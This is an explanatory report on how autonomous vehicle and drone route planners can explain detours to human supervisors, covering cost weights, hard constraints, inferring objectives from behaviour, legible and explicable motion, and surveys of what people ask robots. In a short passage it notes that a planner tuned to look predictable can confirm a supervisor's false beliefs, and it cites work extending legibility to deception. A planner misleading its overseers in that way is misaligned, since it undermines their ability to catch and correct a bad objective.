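# How Autonomous Vehicles and Drones Explain Their Route Choices to Human Supervisors

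## Why autonomous vehicles take indirect routes, and what their supervisors must decide

An autonomous vehicle is a car, ship or aircraft that steers itself for at least part of a journey. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Most of them still have a human *supervisor*, often in an office many kilometres away, who watches one or more vehicles and can approve, question or overrule what they do. The program that chooses the route is the *planner*. Sometimes it chooses a longer route than the supervisor would have drawn because of something the supervisor cannot see on the screen, such as an airspace rule, a risk to people on the ground or another vehicle on a crossing path. Research on explaining route choices aims to show supervisors the reason for a detour, so that they can tell a sensible one from a mistake.

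*Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, explains why drone traffic still needs someone to watch it. There will be too many drones for controllers to direct each one, so software has to do most of the traffic management. But no automation is completely reliable yet, and a software failure around airports, where crewed aircraft take off and land, could cause a collision.

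### The supervisor's job

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that steers a ship clear of other traffic. When the system detects a risk of collision or grounding, it alerts the supervisor and proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor then chooses between approving the manoeuvre and taking control of the ship.

Remote supervision varies more among driverless vehicles. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do, and the replies, including one from the truck company Aurora (2026), describe quite different jobs. Motional's arrangement is the most like the ship's. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent may approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to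 get round a blockage. May Mobility's agents also approve driving choices that a vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Aurora's staff only give information or advice when a truck requests it. The most powerful are Tesla's operators, who may change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, the human agents are supervisors only in a loose sense. They answer specific requests instead of watching the cars continuously, and the car's software may use or reject their answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

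Drone delivery is designed for one pilot to supervise many aircraft. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a set of slides from the delivery company Wing, gives a ratio of one pilot to 32 aircraft under the US rules for air carriers (Part 135), one to 50 in Australia, and one to 100 under the US rules for small drones (Part 107). The small-drone rules normally limit a pilot to one aircraft at a time, but a *Certificate of Waiver* from the Federal Aviation Administration lifts that limit for Wing. The slides also list a cruising speed of 104 km/h and a delivery distance of 10 km, so a full-length round trip takes about twelve minutes, excluding the delivery itself. A pilot with 32 such flights in the air would get a new route about every 22 seconds, which is too little time to study each one.

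In 2022 Wing described a system that plans its own routes, with no human interaction on individual flights, while pilots oversee many flights across a whole service area. The California Attorney General (2026), in comments on a federal review of drone delivery, described a similar arrangement, in which remote pilots enter the flight information and software coordinates the routes. So the usual decision for a drone supervisor is whether to interrupt a route that the drone will otherwise follow.

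US rules may soon call this job "flight coordinator". The proposed Part 108, a framework for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, would have operators appoint flight coordinators where needed to monitor flights and intervene if necessary, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*. It is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, that the final text was still under federal review.

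Delivery drones already take indirect routes for reasons that a map does not show. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) notes that every delivery operator uses planning software to vary flight paths, partly to limit how often drones pass over any one place and partly to avoid other aircraft. Raju describes how Wing's software exchanges flight plans with other companies' systems and adjusts its own paths automatically. Two deliveries to the same address on the same afternoon could therefore follow different routes. Part 108 may add another reason, because whether a drone has to give way could depend on whether the other aircraft is broadcasting its position. As Ryan summarises the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone, though not, for example, when it is using an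 airport.

### How a planner chooses a route

A planner represents a map as a set of points joined by links. A point might be a road junction or a position in the air, and a link is a stretch the vehicle can travel between two points. A route is a chain of links from start to destination.

Each link carries one or more *costs*, which are numbers, such as distance or risk to people below, that the planner adds up along the route. Because a kilometre and a unit of risk are different things, each cost also needs a *weight*, which sets how much one unit of it counts against the others. The costs and their weights together make up the *objective*, which the planner minimises. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the supervisor, who usually sees only the resulting route, may well assume different ones.

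Finding the route with the lowest total weight does not require listing every possible route. A classic method starts at the depot and records the lowest total found so far for each point it reaches. It always continues from the point with the smallest total, adds the weight of each onward link, and records any lower total for a neighbouring point. The search can stop when the destination has the smallest total, because every unfinished path already has at least that total and no link has a negative weight. The widely used A* algorithm speeds this up by adding an estimate of the weight still to come. Zou describes these graph-based methods alongside sampling-based ones, which pick random points in open space and join them into a growing tree until a branch reaches the goal.

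The ship planner in the study by Jose and colleagues applies the same principle on a smaller scale. For each of a set of possible changes to course and speed, it predicts where the ship and the vessels around it would go, then adds up seven penalties. These include penalties for collision risk, for departing from the autopilot's course and speed, and for changing suddenly from what the ship was doing a moment before. The planner proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

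A *hard constraint*, by contrast, is a condition that no permitted route may break, whatever the route would save. Examples are the battery's range and a no-fly zone. The planner deletes the links that would break the condition and searches the rest. Some engineers instead give forbidden links a very large penalty, which usually produces the same route. But if every other way is blocked, a planner with a true constraint finds no route, while one with a large penalty sends the vehicle along the forbidden link.

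The existence of a rule does not show whether a planner treats it as a strict constraint or as a cost. Ships must obey international regulations for preventing collisions, yet the ship planner includes compliance as one of its seven costs, so a breach raises the cost of a manoeuvre without ruling it out.

### Three routes to a clinic

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A drone has to carry a package from a depot to a clinic, and its battery is good for any of three routes. Route A is the shortest, at 4.0 km, but 1.0 km of it passes over homes. Route B follows a river for 5.2 km and passes over no homes. Route C, at 4.6 km, also avoids homes but crosses a temporary no-fly zone. The operator has set the weights so that each kilometre costs 1 and each kilometre over homes costs 2 more:

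total = (1 × kilometres in all) + (2 × kilometres over homes)

| Route | Length | Over homes | Total | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 km | 1.0 km | 6.0 | yes |
| B | 5.2 km | none | 5.2 | yes |
| C | 4.6 km | none | 4.6 | no |

The drone flies B, the longest of the three. A supervisor who looks at the map might reasonably ask why.

The drone rejects route A because its total is 0.8 higher than B's. A is 1.2 km shorter, but its kilometre over homes adds a penalty of 2.0. The choice depends on the weights. If a kilometre over homes added only 1.0, A would total 5.0, below B's 5.2, and the drone would take it.

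The drone rejects C because the route crosses a closed zone, even though C has the lowest total of all. Changing the weights would not open C, but the drone would fly that route if the zone expired or the authority that closed the zone granted an exception. "Why B?" on its own therefore has no single answer, because the homes explain why the drone chose B over A, and the closed zone explains why it chose B over C.

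The *foil* is the route the supervisor expected, which is compared with the chosen route. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this route and not that one?" In Jose and colleagues' formal definition for their planner, the explanation draws on the costs that are lower for the chosen manoeuvre (the "fact") than for the foil. The definition assumes that the planner was free to choose the foil. It works well for route A but gives no useful explanation for route C, because C is shorter than B and has the same cost for homes.

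*Transparency* is a broader term that means showing what the system perceives, intends and computes, whether or not anyone asks. A display that shades the no-fly zone and prints the three totals is transparent in this sense. Zou distinguishes operational transparency, which covers the system's state, actions and goals, from engineering transparency, which covers the algorithm's inner workings. Jose and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for information about what the system perceives and is currently doing, and place its objectives and its reasons for a decision under explainability.

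An explanation, finally, is *faithful* if it gives the reason that actually determined the choice, not just a plausible one. Suppose the supervisor asks why the drone did not take A, and the display cites a no-fly zone in the area. The zone exists, but it played no part in the comparison between A and B. If the clinic later needs the package urgently, a supervisor who thinks A is forbidden will not consider it, although the operator could decide that saving a minute justifies flying a kilometre over homes. The opposite mistake is worse, because a supervisor who thinks the closed zone on C is just another drawback to weigh may decide to send the drone through it.

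### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose the supervisor sees the drone turn towards the river, takes this for a fault and orders it onto route A. The drone saves 1.2 km, or about forty seconds at the cruising speed of Wing's aircraft. But it flies a kilometre over the homes that the operator set the weights to protect, and the other drones get less attention while the supervisor deals with it. One needless takeover like this may do little harm, but a supervisor who overrules every detour has in effect set the weight on homes to zero.

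The other error is to accept a bad route. Suppose a festival has drawn a crowd to the river bank, and the planner's map records homes but not crowds. Route B still totals 5.2, and "B avoids the homes" is still a faithful explanation because it gives the planner's actual reason, but the route is bad. A supervisor who knows about the festival may notice that the planner has missed the crowd if the explanation makes clear that homes are the only thing on the ground that the planner counts. Vaguely calling B "the safest route" would hide this omission.

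*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's good proposals and rejecting its bad ones. A supervisor who never intervenes avoids needless takeovers but lets every bad route through. It would therefore be a mistake to judge an explanation only by how much more willing it makes people to accept the planner's proposals.

Human judgement can also make things worse, as a case from Austin, Texas, shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. It was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while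 the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The question was about what the car had perceived, not which route it should take, but the agent's error was of the second kind, letting a bad move through.

All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance, and the case does seem to show a limit to it. A final check for obstacles in the car's path would probably not have helped, because the mistake was about what the bus was signalling. Outsiders cannot work out a rate for either kind of error, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in.

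## Why the route alone does not reveal the objective

Supervisors can learn part of a planner's objective by watching the routes it chooses. In the clinic example, the drone flew route B, which is 1.2 km longer than route A but avoids A's kilometre over homes. Suppose an onlooker knows that the planner counts only distance and homes, and that each kilometre of distance adds 1 to the total. The onlooker can then conclude that a kilometre over homes adds more than 1.2. The operator had set this figure at 2, but 1.3 or 50 would have produced the same flight.

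Suppose that on a second trip the drone flies over 1 km of homes to save 3 km. The figure must then be below 3, so it could be anything between 1.2 and 3. On a third trip, avoiding 1 km of homes would add 2.5 km. The drone would fly over the homes with the operator's figure of 2, but go around them with a figure of 2.8. After watching the first two trips, the supervisor still cannot tell which route to expect.

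The onlooker may also be wrong about which factors the planner considers. The first trip would look the same if flying over the homes were banned, if the navigation had a fault, or if the planner favoured rivers, perhaps because a drone that fails over water is less likely to hit anyone. The second trip rules out a general ban on flying over homes, but not a ban that covers only the first neighbourhood.

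The river theory is harder to rule out. A bonus of 0.24 for each kilometre along the river lowers route B from 5.2 to 3.95, just below A's 4.0, even with no weight on homes. It also explains why the drone did not take route C, which in fact crosses the closed zone. The theory also fits the second trip, where a planner that ignored homes would have taken the shorter way. A supervisor who holds this theory can account for every flight so far, even though it includes neither of the real reasons.

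### Inferring weights from behaviour

Much of the research on this problem speaks of *reward*, which is cost with the sign reversed, so that the planner maximises it. The usual assumption is that reward is linear in a set of features:

reward(route) = θ₁ × φ₁(route) + θ₂ × φ₂(route) + …

Each φ is a feature of the route, such as kilometres over homes, and each θ is that feature's weight. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the weights from behaviour. In its basic form, it assumes that the observed route was the best available, so the route's reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative. Each alternative therefore yields an inequality that eliminates the weights that would have favoured it. Comparing B with A eliminates every figure for homes below 1.2.

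Many different sets of weights usually fit the observed behaviour. Behaviour can reveal only the ratios between weights, because doubling all of them changes no route. Setting every weight to zero also fits any behaviour, since all routes then tie. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) avoids both problems by fixing the overall magnitude of the weights at 1.

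Hard constraints make the objective even harder to infer. An onlooker who doesn't know about the closed zone compares B with C and gets the inequality 5.2 ≤ 4.6. No weight on homes can make this true, because neither route crosses any. The onlooker must either conclude that the planner made a mistake or add a feature, such as the river bonus, to make the inequality hold. If constraints leave only one permitted route, every possible set of weights predicts that route, so the onlooker learns nothing about the weights by watching the drone fly it.

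### Choosing routes that teach

Some trips reveal more about a vehicle's objective than others, so designers can choose those trips and show them to people in advance. Huang, Held and colleagues did this with a simulated autonomous car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017). On an empty highway, the car keeps to its lane at the speed limit, whatever the weights in its objective. If it speeds up to cut in ahead of another car, the maneuver reveals something about how it trades safety against efficiency.

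The researchers' program searched 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car, for a short series of examples that would lead a viewer to the true weights. It scored each series by the belief the viewer should end up with:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

The difficult term is P(example | θ), which describes how a person interprets what the car does. A perfect reasoner would rule out any weights under which the example was not exactly optimal, and the program needed to show such a reasoner only one example. People cannot judge optimality that finely, so the researchers tried several rougher models of a viewer. In the one that worked best, the viewer rules out weights only if they would have sent the car along a path physically far from the one on screen.

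To test the examples, the researchers recruited 191 people online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations with four possible trajectories in each, and tried to pick the one that matched the car's driving style. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and this rating became their score if they were right, or was made negative if they were wrong. Examples chosen with the best rough model led to higher scores than the single example meant for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher scores than eight situations picked at random (p = 0.23). The random situations represented learning from whatever the car happened to encounter.

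The reason was one-sided examples. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither. The researchers then added examples until every strategy appeared, and this version did outperform the random situations, though narrowly (p = 0.049, before correction for the number of comparisons). The number of examples made no difference. This suggests that the second trip is worth showing to a drone supervisor, because someone who has seen only the first may conclude that the drone never flies over homes.

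Lee and colleagues made the related point that an example teaches most when it contradicts what the viewer expected. Their delivery robot crosses a grid that contains patches of mud. Each step has a reward of −1, and mud has a reward of −3. In the first example, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, so the viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step. The viewer may now think that the robot avoids mud however long the detour. In the next example, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. The viewer learns that the penalty for mud is at most four times the penalty for a step, just as the drone's second trip put an upper limit on the penalty for homes.

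Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this kind of surprise. It generates alternatives by changing one action and then returning to the best behaviour. This can produce a route few people would imagine, in which a robot carefully avoids mud at the start and then drives into it. Lee and colleagues instead modelled the weights a viewer might still think possible. Their program drew samples from this model, worked out the route each sample predicted, and chose the example that would rule out the most remaining beliefs. It then updated the model and repeated the process.

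In the experiment, 216 participants each learned three simple grid tasks and then predicted the robot's best path in new layouts. Compared with the standard examples, the surprising ones lowered accuracy on easy layouts from 90% to 83% and raised it on hard layouts from 37% to 44%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and people reported more mental effort with the surprising examples. The method therefore helped most with the subtle trade-offs that a supervisor is likely to misjudge, but people still got more than half of the hard layouts wrong.

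*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) later added quizzes between the examples and gave extra lessons to people who answered wrongly. It measured *regret*, the reward lost by following the path a participant predicted instead of the robot's best one. Average regret was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with examples alone. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks.

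At the end, Lee asked people to guess the weights and checked only whether each had the right sign, that is, whether they knew what the robot sought and what it avoided. In both tasks, about 45% of those with recorded answers failed even this test, though many of them could still predict a fair number of paths. Lee suspects that some participants imitated the robot's behaviour without working out the reasons behind it, especially in the harder task. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) found that people who did reason from the robot's behaviour to its weights made the best predictions.

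Learning to imitate a robot's route choices may be enough for someone who only has to keep out of its way. A supervisor who can overrule the planner also needs to know the reason for a route, because a familiar-looking detour might come from a weight that the operator could reasonably set aside for an urgent delivery, or from a ban that nobody in the office may lift.

### Stating the weights directly

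A simpler approach is to tell people the weights. Sanneman and Shah, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward function and found that direct information about the reward worked well at every level of task complexity. Lee's thesis reports that in both of Sanneman and Shah's test settings, direct information beat Highlights, which shows people the moments when the best and worst actions differ most in value. This seriously challenges teaching by example, at least where a system has a short list of weights that can be shown on a screen.

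Sanneman and Shah found that people understood rewards with more features less well and had to work harder to understand them. Giving people all or nearly all of the reward information also raised their workload. Abstractions of the reward, which leave out some of the detail, did better than every other approach except direct information, and in complex settings they required less work. Sanneman (2023) reaches a similar view from a longer series of experiments in the thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, but adds that the right abstraction depends on the setting and the user. For a pilot supervising dozens of drones, "homes count for twice as much as distance" is probably more useful than a table of fifteen weights.

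A person who knows the weights still has to work out the route by scoring every plausible path, as the planner does. That is easy with three routes to a clinic but hopeless across a city. Lee and colleagues used this argument to support demonstrations, and cited an earlier experiment by Sukkerd and others suggesting that people understand a robot better when examples accompany the numbers. A list of weights also leaves out the hard constraints, so a supervisor who knew both of the drone's weights exactly would expect it to fly route C.

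### Shaping the route for an onlooker

So far the planner has chosen its routes without regard to who was watching. It could also take the onlooker into account and fly a route that is easier to understand. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two ways in which movement can be easy to understand, and showed that they can conflict. They correspond to two probabilities:

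- *Predictability* is P(route | goal). It is high when someone who already knows the goal would expect this route.
- *Legibility* is P(goal | route so far). It is high when someone who does not know the goal can work it out early from the movement.

When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles standing side by side, for example, the predictable movement is a direct reach, but an onlooker cannot tell which bottle the arm will pick up during the first half of the movement. If the target is the right-hand bottle, the legible movement starts by swinging out to the right to make that clear, though a viewer who already knew the target would find the swing odd.

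Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out the mathematics behind both. The model assumes that people expect a robot to be roughly rational, so that a route's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises:

P(route | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the route)

The relevant cost is the one in the supervisor's *mental model*, that is, in what the supervisor believes about the map, the rules and the planner. Applied to the three routes to the clinic, the formula gives very different predictions for different beliefs:

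| The supervisor believes that | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| only distance counts and every route is open | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| distance and homes count and every route is open | 14% | 31% | 56% |
| distance and homes count and C is closed | 31% | 69% | 0% |

Route B is the planner's best choice in all three rows, but only a supervisor who knows about both the homes and the closure can predict it.

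Bayes' rule inverts the formula to infer goals from routes, as in legibility, and it can infer weights in the same way. Suppose a supervisor knows that C is closed and thinks each kilometre over homes is equally likely to add a penalty of 2 or 0.5. The probability that the drone chooses B is 69% if the penalty is 2 and 33% if it is 0.5. After seeing the drone fly B, the supervisor should put the chance that the penalty is 2 at 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.33), or about 68%. That is higher than the initial 50%, but one flight still leaves a lot of doubt.

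A *legible route* raises this second kind of probability through exaggeration. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in studies with novice users that exaggerating a robot's movement made its intent clearer, but only up to a point. Beyond that point the movement became confusing, and people were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. For example, a drone that made a huge loop away from the homes might well look broken.

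*Explicable planning* aims for predictability instead. The planner estimates which route the supervisor expects and penalizes departures from it, so the vehicle accepts extra distance or risk to match that expectation. Suppose the supervisor considers only distance and expects route A. Under the operator's weights, A totals 6.0 and B totals 5.2, so any penalty above 0.8 for leaving the expected route makes the drone fly A.

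A related method in Dragan's summary gives up some efficiency at the start of a plan so that the rest of the plan becomes obvious. In user studies, people seemed to find it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way. This can also be worthwhile for a drone operator when the loss of efficiency is small, because saving a pilot's attention may matter more than avoiding a few hundred metres of extra flying.

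Neither approach works when a hard constraint determines the route. A supervisor who knows the weights but not the closure expects route C, yet the planner cannot send the drone through a closed zone, however large the penalty for surprising people. It could pick the permitted route that looks most like C, but the supervisor would still see an unexplained bend. Legibility does not help either, because a drone skirting an invisible boundary looks much like one following a river. A wider swing would not reveal the boundary, and the battery may not allow one. In these cases the supervisor is missing a fact about the map, and the system should supply it.

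Flying the expected route can mislead the supervisor even when nothing forbids that route. If the drone takes A to match the supervisor's expectations, the supervisor sees it fly over homes to save 1.2 km and infers that it gives the homes a weight below 1.2, when the real weight is 2. This confirms a false belief, and the supervisor will be more surprised when a larger risk outweighs the penalty and the drone makes a detour. A planner that can raise the probability of a true belief can also raise that of a false one, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

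People may not notice or mind when a robot's behaviour is uninformative. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people built a tower of blocks with a robot arm. With the "opaque" version of the robot, participants identified which type of partner they had only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But they earned more points with it than with the transparent version and rated the two about the same. That may be a good result for stacking blocks, but a supervisor's job includes catching a bad objective, and satisfaction ratings would not show that a robot's behaviour had made this harder.

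### When the objective itself is wrong

So far, the planner has had the right objective and the supervisor has needed to learn it. Sometimes, though, the weights in the objective are wrong and somebody has to correct them. The same ambiguity makes it hard to find the fault by watching the robot, because any of several wrong weights can produce the same bad route.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied this problem in a robot that learns its weights from human demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to a nearby laptop. The distance to the laptop then varies widely across the demonstrations, and the learning program cannot determine whether the person did not care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. Their method looks for features that vary in this way,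 estimates which ones are likely to matter, and requests new demonstrations focused on those.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. In the first, the robot requested demonstrations but gave no guidance. In the second, participants watched the arm perform the movement it had learned, then tried to correct it. In the third, the experimenter read out a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about, either the distance to the laptop or the distance to a person. The experimenter always named the right feature. All participants knew the four aims of the task from the start.

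After watching the robot, participants often misidentified the feature that needed correcting. When they heard the feature's name, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. The robot's learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale with the spoken explanation, but worsened slightly with no guidance (−0.018) and after watching (−0.016).

Those last figures overstate the explanation's benefit, however, because only in that condition did the learning program give extra weight to the feature people had in mind. The reason for this was that only that condition gave good grounds for identifying the feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the explanation condition did no better than the others (−0.017). The benefit seems to come from identifying the feature to both the person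 and the program, and the new demonstrations were not clearly better in themselves. Workload did not differ significantly either. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

Participants could also misunderstand the robot when it named a feature. When they heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some moved the arm as far from the laptop as they could. Others took the sentence as a request to show a safe working distance, and ended up with the arm closer to the laptop than before. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the name with a picture of the intended behaviour.

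The method can identify only features on its list. It could not generate a question about the festival crowd on the river bank because the planner's map has no entry for crowds, so there is no crowd weight to be uncertain about.

After someone corrects an objective, the supervisor still has to judge whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that users tend to assume their feedback has helped. In an online study, people judged updates more accurately when they saw the old and new behaviour side by side in situations chosen to highlight the differences. An operator who lowered the drone's weight on homes from 2 to 1 could compare the two versions on the clinic delivery, where the old planner flies route B and the new one flies route A. Comparing them on the second trip would show no change, because both versions would fly over the homes.

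## Finding out what the supervisor is asking

Before a system can explain a route, it has to establish what the supervisor wants to know and, often, which foil the supervisor has in mind. Some questions about a route do not ask for a reason at all. Most of those a drone supervisor might ask fall into six types:

| Type | Example | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Why this route? | "Why are you following the river?" | Work out the foil, then compare |
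| Why not that one? | "Why didn't you take A?" | Compare B with A |
| Why did you stop or fail? | "Why are you still at the depot?" | Find what blocks every route |
| What will you do next? | "Where do you leave the river?" | Read out the plan |
| What would you do if...? | "What if the closed zone opened?" | Plan again with that change |
| How do you choose in general? | "Do you always avoid homes?" | State the costs, weights and hard constraints |

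These questions differ in how much reasoning they require. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts robots' explanations by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose three steps are seeing, doing and imagining. A robot can answer "what are you doing?", "how?" and a plain "why?" from its current plan and the facts behind it. "Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs on the top step, imagining, because the robot has to go back to the plan and work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

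### Where the answer may lie

Even when the foil is clear, the reason for rejecting it can lie in several places. In 2021, Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, distinguished five. Their subject, motion planning, covers the movements of a robot's arm as well as its path across a room, but the categories also fit a drone:

- *Cost.* The foil has a higher total than the chosen route, as A does.
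- *Constraints.* The foil breaks a hard constraint, as C does.
- *Algorithm settings.* The planner never found the foil, perhaps because it stopped searching too soon.
- *Robot design.* The vehicle cannot manage the foil, but a different one could, for example a drone with a larger battery.
- *Environment.* Something in the surroundings rules out the foil or makes it worse, such as a crane beside the route.

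The categories overlap, since the closed zone is both a constraint and a fact about the environment. To find a constraint explanation, the program looks for a set of constraints whose removal would produce the expected route. With *n* constraints there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, so three constraints give 8 sets and ten give 1,024.

Algorithm settings matter because they can explain cases in which the supervisor is right and the planner is wrong. The graph search described earlier always finds the route with the lowest total cost if it runs to the end, but a planner that samples random points and stops after a fixed time may miss a better route. Brandão and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that had to go round a table to reach a shelf. Given 10 seconds, the planner chose a path round one side. When the researchers asked why it had not chosen the other side, their program kept searching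 and, after about 30 seconds, found a path close to the one they had proposed. It then gave the short time limit as the reason, whereas a system that could explain routes only by their costs could not have answered correctly.

### What planning experts want to know

The same group asked 29 specialists what needs explaining. Nearly all were academics, with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. *How experts explain motion planner output*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, lists five questions drawn from their replies: why the planner failed, why it chose an unexpected motion, why it took so long, why the cost was not lower, and why two constraints conflict.

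The experts' answers depended on how the survey worded the question. They mostly named features of the algorithm, such as a poor starting guess, when asked for typical reasons for failures and odd motions, but many named features of the problem itself, such as an object out of reach or a cluttered room, when asked which explanations would be useful. Seven of the 29 also wanted hints about what to change. If people who know how the algorithm works would still rather hear about the obstacle, a drone pilot surely would too.

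Fleets raise further questions. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four experts whose work covered warehouses, mines and computer games, then sent a questionnaire to ten more. Their list of questions includes why one robot waited for another, why a robot took a different path from the one the user expected, and why an area became congested. Some questions concern patterns over many runs that a pilot with 32 drones could well notice, such as why the same robot always gets priority.

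Several participants also observed that bad behaviour often starts with one event, such as a robot blocking a path, and then spreads. The answer to "why is this drone waiting?" may therefore involve another drone that the supervisor has not looked at.

The survey closest to drone supervision is Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn's *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023). They gave 26 experts on robot swarms a scenario in which drones search for survivors after a hurricane. In one part, the swarm suddenly stops on its way. Path planning, with 22 explanations and 14 questions, was the second most frequent topic in the replies, after agreement among the drones. One expert asked why the swarm had followed this route and not another. Another expected remote operators to check often what the swarm would do next, and a third asked what would happen if two tasks were swapped.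 But the researchers had asked for questions that would help debug a failure, so the counts do not show what people ask on an ordinary flight.

The two studies by Brandão's group have a different bias. Both treat an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and the multi-robot study rewrote other questions into that form. "What should I change to get this behaviour?" became "why did I not get this behaviour?", with the change as the answer. The resulting list is tidy, but it hides how often people want something other than a reason.

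### What other people ask

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected questions from a broader group of 100 people recruited online, only four of whom had ever programmed a robot. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The researchers drew these from a pool of 15 videos and seven reports. Participants wrote down questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

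This produced 1,893 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79%. The largest category, at 21.4%, was questions about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature at which it had cooked the food. Questions about its abilities made up 12.6%, and questions about how well the task had gone made up 10.7%. Why-questions came fourth, at about a tenth. People named an alternative in only 28% of those, so in most cases the robot would have had to infer which alternative they had in mind.

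Why-questions did even worse on importance. Their average rating, adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, was 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories. Only questions about the robot's "mental state", such as whether it had enjoyed the task, scored lower, at 3.53. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something or how it would catch its own mistakes, scored highest, at 4.01.

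This result challenges the field's focus on why-questions, but it does not show that they are unimportant. The gap between 4.01 and 3.58 is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but modest, and every category averaged more than 3.5. Participants also rated only questions they had thought of themselves, and someone worried enough to ask what happens when the robot drops a plate probably thinks the answer matters.

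People asked different questions depending on whether they read a report of the robot's work or watched a video of it. Questions about the details of what it had done made up 36% of those asked about written reports but 16% of those about videos. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who comes back to a finished task is more like someone reading a report than someone watching a video. A pilot who glances at one flight among dozens may likewise need to ask what the drone has done before asking why.

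Household robots are an imperfect stand-in for vehicles in other ways. Someone watching a robot fold a shirt has nothing to approve or overrule. Most of the robots in the study also just did their job, whereas a detour is unexpected, and surprise makes people want reasons. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described odd behaviour by a kitchen robot to 33 people. In one scenario, the user asks it to clear the cups from the table, and it goes to open the dishwasher first. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

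The household figures therefore probably understate how often a supervisor will ask why. The participants' interest in potential problems is more likely to carry over to supervisors, who have to decide whether to step in before anything goes wrong. A supervisor could sensibly ask about route B, "What will you do if the wind picks up over the river?" But none of these participants was responsible for a real vehicle, so the percentages are a poor guide to what supervisors in a control room would ask.

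### Identifying the foil

The most direct way to learn which route the supervisor expected is to let the supervisor draw it. In the prototype by Brandão and colleagues, the user sets a few points and the program joins them up. People find it hard to draw a route that a robot could follow, so the program checks the drawing against the constraints. If the drawing breaks one, the program looks for the nearest workable route, shows it with a "do you mean" prompt, and compares costs. The researchers tried this with a drawn arm movement that would have hit an object behind the robot.

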